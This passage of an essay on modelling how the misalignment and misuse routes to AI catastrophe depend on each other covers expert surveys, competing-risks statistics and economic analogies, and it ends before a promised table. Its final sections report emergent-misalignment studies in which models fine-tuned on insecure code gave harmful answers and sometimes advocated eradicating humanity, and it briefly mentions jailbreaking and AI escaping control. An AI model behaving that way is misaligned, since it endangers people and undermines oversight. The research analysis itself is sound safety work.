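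Readers have tried to use the survey to compare interventions anyway. One commenter assigned each scenario to a field of work and calculated that improving cooperation would be only about half as valuable as working on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results supported this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Cooperation would then act on a driver common to both risks, so its value can't be estimated from the share of any one scenario.

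A cause share can change while the route probability stays the same, which may explain another result. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues noted that these respondents may have come to expect something else to happen first, so a modeler who treated the lower share as good news about alignment could be badly wrong.

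In reply to a question, Clarke reported only weak correlations between belief in one scenario and belief in another. These correlations describe how respondents differ from one another, so we can't use them to judge whether the same futures carry both risks. They are also hard to interpret, because dividing 100% among several answers pushes the correlations between them below zero. If six answers always add up to 100% and vary equally from person to person, the average correlation between pairs is −0.2, whatever respondents believe about dependence.

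### Checking a total against its parts

If an expert gives a total probability of catastrophe as well as one for each route, the modeler can check whether the answers are coherent. If the expert gives 20% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, the total must be between 20% and 30%. A total of 18% is too low, because the total should include every future in which misalignment leads to catastrophe. A total of 33% means the expert either made a mistake or included something else, such as the structural route. The modeler should find out which before calculating σ. With more than two routes, the total must still be between the largest single probability and the sum of them all.

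The test sums estimates, so they must all cover the same period and the same severity of harm. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that severity varies between published studies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes close to meeting this requirement. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of several hazards and from any cause. All the questions defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For catastrophes by 2100, the superforecasters' medians were about 4% for nuclear weapons, 2% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a median of 1% for natural pathogens. These medians add up to about 8%, but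 the median for catastrophe from any cause was about 9%.

The total is therefore too high to come from these four hazards alone, even if they never overlap. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the superforecasters may have included other causes, and the medians may come from different people. But it means nobody can estimate an overlap from the published medians. The tournament also treated AI as a single hazard, so even coherent answers would have shown how AI risk overlaps with nuclear risk, not how misalignment overlaps with misuse.

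Williams gives some bioweapon forecasts as the sum of the forecasts for states and for other groups. This sum double-counts any future in which both attack, which would matter if the same breakthrough made both attacks likely.

Experts' estimates for one route can also be inconsistent with their estimates for the overall risk, as an AI Impacts survey shows. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and put different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%,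 compared with 5% for the broader question.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. But if naming a mechanism does raise people's estimates, specifying mechanisms can also distort the results. For example, a modeler who used 5% as the total and 10% for the misalignment route would have -5% left for misuse and structural harm.

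AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the different versions as a check on robustness, and concludes that the median view puts the general risk at 5% or more. That is reasonable for a rough figure, but estimating an overlap requires subtracting one answer from another, so a five-point difference caused by wording can be larger than the overlap itself. Other questions in the same survey were even more sensitive. The researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and suspect that it is largely a framing effect, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

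### When the parts add up to more than 100%

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them an average probability above 10% of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%, which rules out a model that treats these outcomes as mutually exclusive.

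The 18 average probabilities add up to more than 180%, so the risks can't be mutually exclusive. Beyond that, the separate averages barely limit the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If all 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10% and were independent, that chance would be 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it would be only 10%.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* also shows each risk with and without mitigation, which helps identify the risks that experts consider easiest to reduce. But adding up the reductions would overstate the benefit wherever two risks occur in the same futures and a mitigation removes only one of them.

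Overlap matters much less when each component is very unlikely to fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system couldn't help cyberattackers. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. Adding the seven doubts and multiplying the seven levels of confidence both showed that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component. At 99.3%, adding the doubts gives 95.1% overall and multiplying gives 95.2%. If the failures were nested, overall confidence would be 99.3%.

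### Safeguards, separately and together

Another way to learn about substitutability is to ask experts to estimate the risk with neither of two safeguards, with each one alone and with both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study close to this design. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

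The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI developers kept their strongest models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

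The two safeguards together therefore remove about nine tenths of the increase. The combined figure doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. If either alone would lower the risk to 0.7%, they are substitutes, because their separate reductions of 0.55 points add up to more than the 0.85 points they achieve together. A government that could pass only one would still get most of the benefit. If either alone would lower the risk only to 1%, they are complements, and passing only one would give much less than half of the benefit.

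The experts said how their forecasts would change depending on the measures in place, so their individual responses may show whether the two safeguards can substitute for each other. But both safeguards protect against the misuse of biology, so the answer would not show whether better protection against misuse makes up for worse protection against misalignment.

None of the studies described here has published estimates from the same people of the probability of each of two AI routes and the probability of both. The surveys asked about total risk, causes or one risk at a time. The gap is due to the questions as much as to limits in expert knowledge, since a question about the chance of both would take each respondent only a minute or two to answer.

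The biological study supports another coherence test. A baseline forecast should be the average of the forecasts with and without some condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. The median expert forecast an annual risk of 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments by early 2026. Someone who gives that forecast and a baseline of 0.3% can't give the condition a probability above 20%, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, so the answers seem consistent.

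The condition turned out to be true almost immediately, when the Institute and the research organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But experts who learn that AI has passed a test years early may decide that the test was easier than they thought, or less relevant to making weapons. The virology test, like Cybench, is only an indicator of capability, so a forecast conditional on how many people can make a virus would be more useful.

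### Getting at the overlap indirectly

An expert may struggle to imagine a future in which both routes would lead to catastrophe but one does so before the other can. A conditional tree avoids this difficulty by asking about an earlier event. The expert estimates how likely the event is, then how likely a catastrophe would be if it happens and if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute has used such trees to look for early events that would change forecasts of AI catastrophe.

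Two trees that share an event can be used to estimate the overlap between their routes. Suppose an expert gives a 25% chance that the leading AI developers abandon their safety commitments by 2030. If they do, the expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% from misalignment and 25% from misuse. If they don't, the chances are 10% and 5%. The weighted averages are the familiar 20% and 10%. If nothing else connects the two routes, both lead to catastrophe in 12.5% of the futures where the commitments are abandoned and 0.5% of the others, or 3.5% overall. The expert makes five fairly ordinary forecasts and doesn't have to estimate the overlap directly.

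The method measures only the dependence due to the chosen event. An expert who thinks that general government competence also affects both routes would need another branch. It is therefore worth also asking the expert for the conditional probability directly and discussing any large difference between the two estimates.

The Institute has also started a longitudinal panel, which surveys the same experts about AI repeatedly. A panel with separate questions on misalignment and misuse could provide a different kind of evidence. Experts who raised both forecasts after the same news would reveal that they saw a shared cause, even if nobody had asked them about one.

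### Combining the answers of several experts

Averaging experts' answers before multiplying them distorts the overlap between routes, just as it distorts the product of Carlsmith's premises. Suppose half of the experts in a survey give misalignment and misuse each a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, the other half give each a 2% chance, and every expert considers the routes independent. Calculating the overlap for each expert first gives 25% for one group and 0.04% for the other, an average of 12.5%. Averaging the answers to each question first gives 26% for each route, and multiplying these averages gives an overlap of 6.8%.

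The error also overstates the benefit of blocking misuse. With the correct overlap, total risk is 39.5%, and blocking misuse lowers it by 13.5 points to 26%. The incorrect overlap raises the estimated total to 45.2% and the estimated reduction to 19.2 points.

Calculating each expert's overlap before averaging requires that person's full set of answers, but surveys usually publish only a median or mean for each question. Sometimes the full set doesn't exist. AI Impacts, for example, assigned different extinction questions to different people, which tested the effect of wording well but made it impossible to calculate how one person's answers would have combined.

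Neither camp believes the routes are dependent, so the dependence in the pooled answers comes entirely from disagreement between the camps. It still belongs in the joint probability, but policymakers can't act on it as they could on a shared cause.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean (for two estimates, the square root of their product) because it gives very low estimates more influence. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, showed that it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If a coin is equally likely to be strongly biased towards heads or towards tails, the geometric mean gives a 9.9% chance of heads and a 9.9% chance of tails. The commenter also pointed out that a 1% chance of living in a world with no risk would reduce the geometric mean to zero, even if catastrophe were certain in every other world.

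Applying the geometric mean to the two camps gives 1% for both routes, 7% for each route alone and 49% for neither, which add up to only 64%. After scaling these to total 100%, the probability of both routes is 1.6%, about an eighth of the figure from averaging. Each route now has a probability of 12.5%, and 12.5% × 12.5% is 1.6%, so the pooled routes are exactly independent. The pooling method has removed all of the dependence created by the camps' disagreement. This might be defensible if the camps had separate evidence that ought to be combined. If only one camp is right and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is the better choice.

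Discussion can reduce disagreement between experts before anyone pools their estimates. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Barrett and colleagues tried a version in which language models play all the experts, which makes the procedure easy to repeat but not necessarily accurate. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, including mistakes about dependence, so agreement between them deserves less weight than agreement between people with different experience.

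### How well people judge dependence

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking for the chance that misalignment and misuse both occur may lead experts to make the same mistake, because a detailed story in which a misaligned system recruits a terrorist may seem more plausible than either half of it.

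People also confuse the two directions of a conditional probability. In the running example, misalignment would lead to catastrophe in 35% of misuse futures, but misuse would do so in only 17.5% of misalignment futures. An expert who gives the second figure when asked for the first cuts the estimated overlap in half. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that intuition is likely to mislead people handling several conditional probabilities at once, and recommends using an explicit statistical model instead. The model will multiply the probabilities correctly, but the result will still be wrong if the expert misunderstood which conditional probability to give.

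In 2000, Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities were related. Asking directly for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods, and participants found it easier. Some of the other methods often produced mathematically impossible answers. Training and familiarity with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging one person's estimates from several methods.

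This result doesn't apply directly to AI catastrophes, because Clemen and his colleagues studied quantities that vary by degree, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. For two events with probabilities of 20% and 10%, the correlation can only range from −0.17 to 0.67. The overlap of 3.5 points corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13. Many experts would call that negligible, even though it nearly doubles the chance of misalignment when misuse would lead to catastrophe.

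A modeler who prefers to ask about quantities can estimate Kendall's tau by asking experts how likely it is that, of two futures chosen at random, the one with the greater danger from misalignment also has the greater danger from misuse. An answer of two thirds corresponds to a tau of one third, though the overlap still depends on the choice of copula.

When there are only a few AI routes, the conditional question is probably the better main question. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer errors about combinations when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted a description than when they estimated a percentage. A modeler could similarly ask an expert: "Imagine 100 futures in which misuse would lead to catastrophe. In how many would misalignment also lead to one if the misuse never happened?" The modeler can then show the expert the overlap and total that their answer implies,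 and let them revise it. This recommendation is a judgment based on neighboring research, because nobody appears to have compared the question formats for AI catastrophes. A 2017 review of the wider field by Christoph Werner and colleagues found plenty of guidance on eliciting single uncertain quantities, but very little on eliciting the dependence between them.

Conditional forecasts can also be compared with the forecasts people make after a condition comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* concerns Active Site's randomized trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory biology. Before the results came out, forecasters recorded how different outcomes would change their forecasts of biological risk. Afterwards, their forecasts converged into a much narrower range, but they had also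 seen each other's forecasts, so the trial results may not explain all of the convergence.

The same design could reveal what experts believe about dependence between routes. Before a trial of safeguards against misuse, researchers could ask participants how each possible result would change their misalignment forecasts. They could then compare those answers with the revisions participants make after learning the result. An expert who expects no change but then revises the misalignment forecast substantially has probably left a connection between the two routes out of the first answer.

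## Why outcome data alone cannot reveal the dependence

Even a long record of AI catastrophes wouldn't show how the routes depend on each other. Once misuse has destroyed a civilization, nobody can observe whether a misaligned system would have done so ten years later. Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. It also arises in medicine, where doctors can't observe whether a patient who died of a heart attack at 60 would otherwise have died of cancer at 65.

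### One record, several models

An observer has complete records for 1,000 hypothetical planets like Earth over the same century. Misalignment caused a catastrophe on 190 of them and misuse on 90, while 720 had no catastrophe. The cause shares are 19% and 9%. Each row of the table describes a world that would produce this record, with all figures in percent.

| What would have happened without the first catastrophe | Misalignment route | Misuse route | Both | Left after blocking misalignment | Left after blocking misuse |
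|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mutually exclusive routes) | 19 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| The other route sometimes follows (independent routes) | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Misuse always follows misalignment | 19 | 28 | 19 | 28 | 19 |
| Misalignment always follows misuse | 28 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 28 |
| Each always follows the other | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The independent row uses the running example's probabilities of 20% and 10%. Both routes would lead to catastrophe on 2% of planets. If each comes first on half of those, the observer records catastrophe from one route on 19% of planets and from the other on 9%.

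Blocking misalignment could therefore leave a risk of 9% to 28%. At 9% it prevents two thirds of all catastrophes, while at 28% it only delays them. The elasticity σ is just as uncertain, since it is infinite in the first row, 1 in the second and 0 in the other three.

### Tsiatis's theorem

More detailed records would not help, as Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. In the paper, an animal is exposed to several possible causes of death. An experimenter can estimate the "crude" probabilities, the chances that the animal survives to a certain age and later dies of a particular cause. The experimenter usually wants the "net" probabilities, the chances of surviving to each age if only one cause existed. For AI, the crude probabilities correspond to cause shares with dates attached, and the net probabilities to protection levels.

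Tsiatis showed that for any set of crude probabilities, some model with independent causes reproduces them exactly. Data from strongly dependent causes therefore look the same as data from some set of independent causes.

The proof works by building the independent model. Suppose that in one year 2% of the surviving planets have a misalignment catastrophe and 1% have a misuse catastrophe. The modeler can give every surviving planet a 2% chance of the first that year and, independently, a 1% chance of the second. Repeating this with each year's rates reproduces the record almost perfectly. The only discrepancy comes from the one planet in 5,000 to which the model assigns both catastrophes in the same year, and it disappears as the periods get shorter. The method uses only the recorded rates, so it works whatever dependence produced them.

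To find the protection level on a route, the modeler adds up the route's rates over time and calculates e^(−total). If the ratio of misalignment to misuse catastrophes stays at 19 to 9 throughout the century, this gives 0.72^(19/28) = 0.80 for misalignment and 0.72^(9/28) = 0.90 for misuse. These are the protection levels in the independent row, but the calculation gives the same results even if one of the other rows is true.

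More outcome data would not narrow the range of 9% to 28%, because the theorem already assumes that the crude probabilities are "known precisely." Records from a million planets would only give the cause shares more precisely. The exact date of every catastrophe wouldn't narrow the range either, since the crude probabilities already include the dates.

Tsiatis gave an example with two causes, in which the chance of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

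exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂)

The last term makes the causes dependent. If the first cause were the only one, 37% of animals would survive past age 10, whatever the value of δ. With δ = 0.02, an analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate 14%, using a model that fit the data perfectly. Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat such a fit as any confirmation of independence.

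### What the record does rule out

A record still limits the possible route probabilities. Misuse caused a catastrophe on 9% of planets, so its route probability is at least 9%. It can't be above 28%, because neither route led to a catastrophe on the other 72% of planets. The same reasoning gives a range of 19% to 28% for misalignment. These limits are called Peterson's bounds, after the statistician who published them in 1976.

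The range for misuse is 19 percentage points wide, equal to misalignment's cause share. In general, the uncertainty about one route equals the share of catastrophes that other routes caused first. If misalignment had caused a catastrophe on only 1% of planets, blocking it would leave catastrophes on between 9% and 10% of planets.

Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* discusses the same bounds for a machine that can fail in two ways. It calls the bounds pointwise sharp, meaning that the data allow both extremes at any single date. But not every curve between the bounds is possible. For example, if misuse caused a catastrophe on 4% of planets in the second half of the century, the route probability for misuse must have risen by at least four percentage points in those years.

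Mortality statistics show that this problem can persist despite decades of data. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer was essentially the same in 2000 as in 1971, when President Nixon declared war on cancer, while deaths from cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2006) points out that some of the people saved from heart disease may have died of cancer instead, which would hide progress against cancer. Because the two diseases share causes such as smoking and obesity, independence is hard to justify, so the paper calculates bounds instead of assuming it.

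Expert surveys have the same limitation when they ask which route caused the catastrophe. Three experts could all answer 19% for misalignment and 9% for misuse, even if each believed a different one of the first three rows of the table. They would appear to agree, but their forecasts of the risk after blocking misalignment would be 9%, 10% and 28% respectively. Asking more experts the same question would not reveal this disagreement.

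### Assuming the copula

An analyst can get a single answer by assuming the dependence. Ming Zheng and John Klein developed a method for this in *Estimates of marginal survival for dependent competing risks* (1995). In a companion chapter, *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (1996), they showed that competing-risks data determine the net probabilities if the analyst knows the copula. For each short period, the copula implies how far the net probability of avoiding catastrophe by each route must have fallen to produce the recorded catastrophes.

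However, the result depends on a copula that the data can't test. The table shows the results of applying three copulas to the 19% and 9% record, assuming that the ratio between the causes stays constant. Both Clayton versions have θ = 1.

| Assumed copula | Misalignment route | Misuse route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Clayton | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Flipped Clayton | 23% | 15% | 10% |

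Blocking misalignment leaves a risk of 10%, 11% or 15%, depending on the copula. The method is most useful for sensitivity testing, because a modeler can try several plausible copulas and see whether the preferred policy changes.

### Using outside factors

The other way is to use information about how the planets differ. On some planets, for example, companies might screen orders for synthetic DNA, which mainly affects misuse. On others, developers might have better tools for detecting hidden goals in AI systems, which mainly affects misalignment. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by James Heckman and Bo Honoré, gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer applies when such information is available.

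In the main version of the model, each route has a rate of catastrophe that changes over time, and a planet's characteristics multiply this rate by a constant. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, outline the proof, which has three steps:

1. Compare planets at the very beginning. Almost none has had a catastrophe yet, so competition between the routes hasn't distorted the rates. The comparison shows how much each characteristic multiplies the rate for each route.
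2. Choose a later date and compare the survival of planets with every combination of multipliers. This reveals the dependence between the routes.
3. Look at planets where the multiplier for one route is close to zero. Nearly all their catastrophes come from the other route, which shows how the risk from that route develops over time.

This method doesn't require the analyst to choose a copula, but it has other strong requirements. Screening must reduce the misuse rate by the same proportion every year. The planets must also cover every combination of multipliers, from almost no risk on a route to extremely high risk, because the second step can reveal the dependence only for combinations that exist.

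The characteristics must also be unrelated to anything unobserved that affects the risks. This condition would probably fail for AI, since a government careful enough to require DNA screening may also supervise AI developers more closely. Planets with screening would then have less misalignment for a reason other than the screening itself.

In *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, Abbring and Van den Berg later relaxed some of the conditions for a model in which unobserved characteristics cause the dependence. They also extended the results to subjects observed more than once, such as workers with several periods of unemployment, but this can't help with existential catastrophes, which happen to a civilization at most once. *The Identifiability of Dependent Competing Risks Models Induced by Bivariate Frailty Models* requires only an observed characteristic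 with a few possible values, but it restricts the form of the dependence more tightly.

### The same difficulty in economics

Economists have a similar problem estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, even though they can observe output. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms tend to use more capital per worker. But technology changes at the same time and may raise the productivity of one input more than the other, an effect called biased technical change.

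Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker. If technology didn't change, σ is 0.5. But the same data fit a σ of 0.75 if capital's productivity rose by about 10% relative to labor's, because firms then needed less additional capital. They also fit a σ of 0.25 if labor's productivity rose by about 3% relative to capital's.

A longer series adds new observations but also new changes in technology. According to Oberfield and Raval (2014) in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time can't identify the elasticity alone. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating a demand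 curve from prices and quantities when either supply or demand may have shifted. Estimating the demand curve requires something that shifts supply but not demand.

Many studies assume instead that the bias in technology follows a steady trend. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes the problem away, because nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, are more optimistic. They used simulated data to find conditions under which economists can estimate both σ and the bias. They got better results when they modeled the production function together with firms' choices of inputs than when they used a single equation. But Oberfield and Raval think the same simulations show how hard it is to recover the true elasticity, even when the assumptions about technology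 are correct.

The published estimates vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 when each study had equal weight, but fell to 0.5 after a correction for publication bias. This bias arises because researchers tend to discard negative estimates as implausible but keep estimates that are too high by just as much. Giving more weight to the methods Gechert and colleagues considered best lowered the average to 0.3, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.6.

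Gechert and colleagues note that a researcher could find some support in the literature for any value between 0 and 1.5. Differences in method explain part of the spread. Estimates based on firms' demand for capital averaged 0.4, while those based on demand for labor averaged about twice that.

These figures don't measure AI risk, but a similar spread would matter in an AI risk model. In the running example, with the ordinary Clayton copula, blocking misuse reduces total risk by 7.8 points if σ is 0.9 and by 5.1 points if σ is 0.3.

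A more convincing approach compares places. Local amenities affect how many people want to live in an area, and so affect wages, without changing the technology in its factories. Grossman and Oberfield report that a study using this kind of variation found elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual manufacturing plants.

The elasticity of a whole economy differs from that of a single plant. When wages rise, each plant uses more capital per worker, and plants that already rely heavily on capital also gain customers from the others. Oberfield and Raval combined the two effects using data on more than 180,000 US plants in each census. They estimated an average elasticity of about 0.5 within plants and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole in 1987. For AI, an elasticity measured inside one company might similarly differ from the industry's, because safety rules can move customers and researchers between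 companies.

### Compute and researchers at AI companies

The closest attempt to estimate a σ for AI concerns how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research. This affects whether AI systems that do research could rapidly improve themselves without more hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

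The first model estimates σ from how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest AI models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is an impossible value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make experiments and researchers nearly perfect complements.

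The two models give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a full-size experiment. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest AI models use a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies are then buying more of an input that got cheaper in the first model, but that got more expensive in the second.

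| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used as an outside factor | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but using different compute prices lowers the first model's estimate below 1, which makes compute and researchers mild complements. They are more cautious about the data's limits. They had no measure of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in the data, although the second model is meant to estimate how companies substitute between that number and another input.

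They plan randomized trials to estimate σ. Meanwhile, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their work only for the possibility that compute for experiments strongly complements research labor, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

### Changing one route at a time

To learn how two routes depend on each other, an observer needs protection on one to change while protection on the other stays fixed. Suppose someone blocks misuse on planets chosen by coin toss, and misalignment causes a catastrophe on 19% of the planets without the block. The rate on the blocked planets then shows how often misalignment would have caused a catastrophe where misuse would otherwise have caused one first. A rate of 19% would mean never, 28% would mean always, and independent routes would give 20%.

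If someone blocks misalignment instead on a third group of planets, and 10% of them have a misuse catastrophe, then both routes would lead to catastrophe on 20% + 10% − 28% = 2% of planets. As before, this assumes that blocking one route doesn't change the other.

The coin toss is essential because, if careful governments were the ones that blocked misuse, they might also reduce misalignment from 28% to 20% by supervising developers. The routes would then look independent even though misalignment would have followed every misuse catastrophe. A treaty that ended racing would cause a similar problem, because it would change protection on both routes.

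The number of planets the observer needs also depends on the size of the change. An 80% chance of distinguishing 19% from 28% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 350 planets per group. Distinguishing 19% from 20% requires about 25,000 per group. If the policy only halved misuse and the routes were independent, the misalignment figure would rise to just 19.5%, and detecting that rise would require about 100,000 planets per group.

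## Which experiments and incident records could narrow the range

Researchers can randomly switch safeguards on and off in AI systems, although they can't run a comparable experiment on the whole world. They can also continue a test after the first failure, so if a model helps a simulated attacker and then disobeys its operator, they can observe both failures. This avoids the problem of competing risks, in which one failure prevents another from being observed.

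To judge how much a piece of evidence could narrow the range, it helps to ask which link between routes it covers, whether protection changed on one route but not the other, and how far the result would carry over from a test or minor incident to a catastrophe.

### Correlated capabilities

An AI system's skill at finding software flaws could help criminals, or help the system escape control if it is misaligned. If skill at one dangerous task usually comes with skill at others, general capability is a plausible common cause of risk from both misuse and misalignment.

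Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both analyses used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate data.

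Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because new models beat old ones at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the adjustment may have made no difference. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, but the later group contained only four models.

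The unadjusted correlation is more relevant to uncertainty about how capable AI will be in 2040, because that uncertainty includes progress over time. The adjusted correlation is better for comparing systems that are available in the same month.

A single capability score also misses some differences between skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that one score predicted benchmark results well, but it cites an analysis in which a second component separated AI systems strong at coding from those strong at vision and mathematics. A risk model with separate nodes for cyberattacks and biological weapons may therefore need more than one capability node.

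These correlations don't measure dependence between routes, because catastrophe also depends on who has access to a system, what safeguards it has and how people respond. Suppose the danger on each route has a correlation of 0.4 with the capability relevant to it, and the two capabilities have Zhu's average correlation of 0.79. If nothing else connects the routes, the correlation between the dangers is 0.4 × 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.13. With the running example's probabilities and a Gaussian copula, which models dependence using a joint normal distribution, the overlap rises from 2 points to only about 2.7. If both 0.4 correlations were 0.8, it would be about 5.2 points. Benchmarks provide the 0.79 but not the correlation between capability and danger on either route. None of these studies changed one capability to see what happened to another.

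### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to an experiment that spans routes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. Unlike models trained on secure code, it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes advocated eradicating humanity.

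If narrow training can also cause broad misalignment outside the laboratory, someone who trains a model for a narrow criminal purpose might accidentally make it broadly misaligned. That would justify an arrow from misuse to misalignment in a Bayesian network.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues originally found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked after seeing interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

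They also tested 12 open models, training most of them twice with different random seeds. The effect appeared in both runs for only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and in one of the two runs for three others. Stopping training early avoided the effect in five of the seven affected runs, while the models still learned at least 90% of the coding task.

Llama-3.3-70B was among the models that showed no consistent effect from training on insecure code. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training it on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice. They note that their test questions about safety and harm overlap with that training, so some of the misalignment they found may be the trained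 behavior itself rather than a spread to new areas.

A possible remedy also proved sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and further risky training didn't undo it. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. An experiment on dependence has the same weakness if its treatment changes anything besides the protection it is supposed to change.

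The effect on protection against misuse is the most useful result for a model of several routes. The table gives some of Schreiber and Goldstein's scores for GPT-4o, where higher is better.

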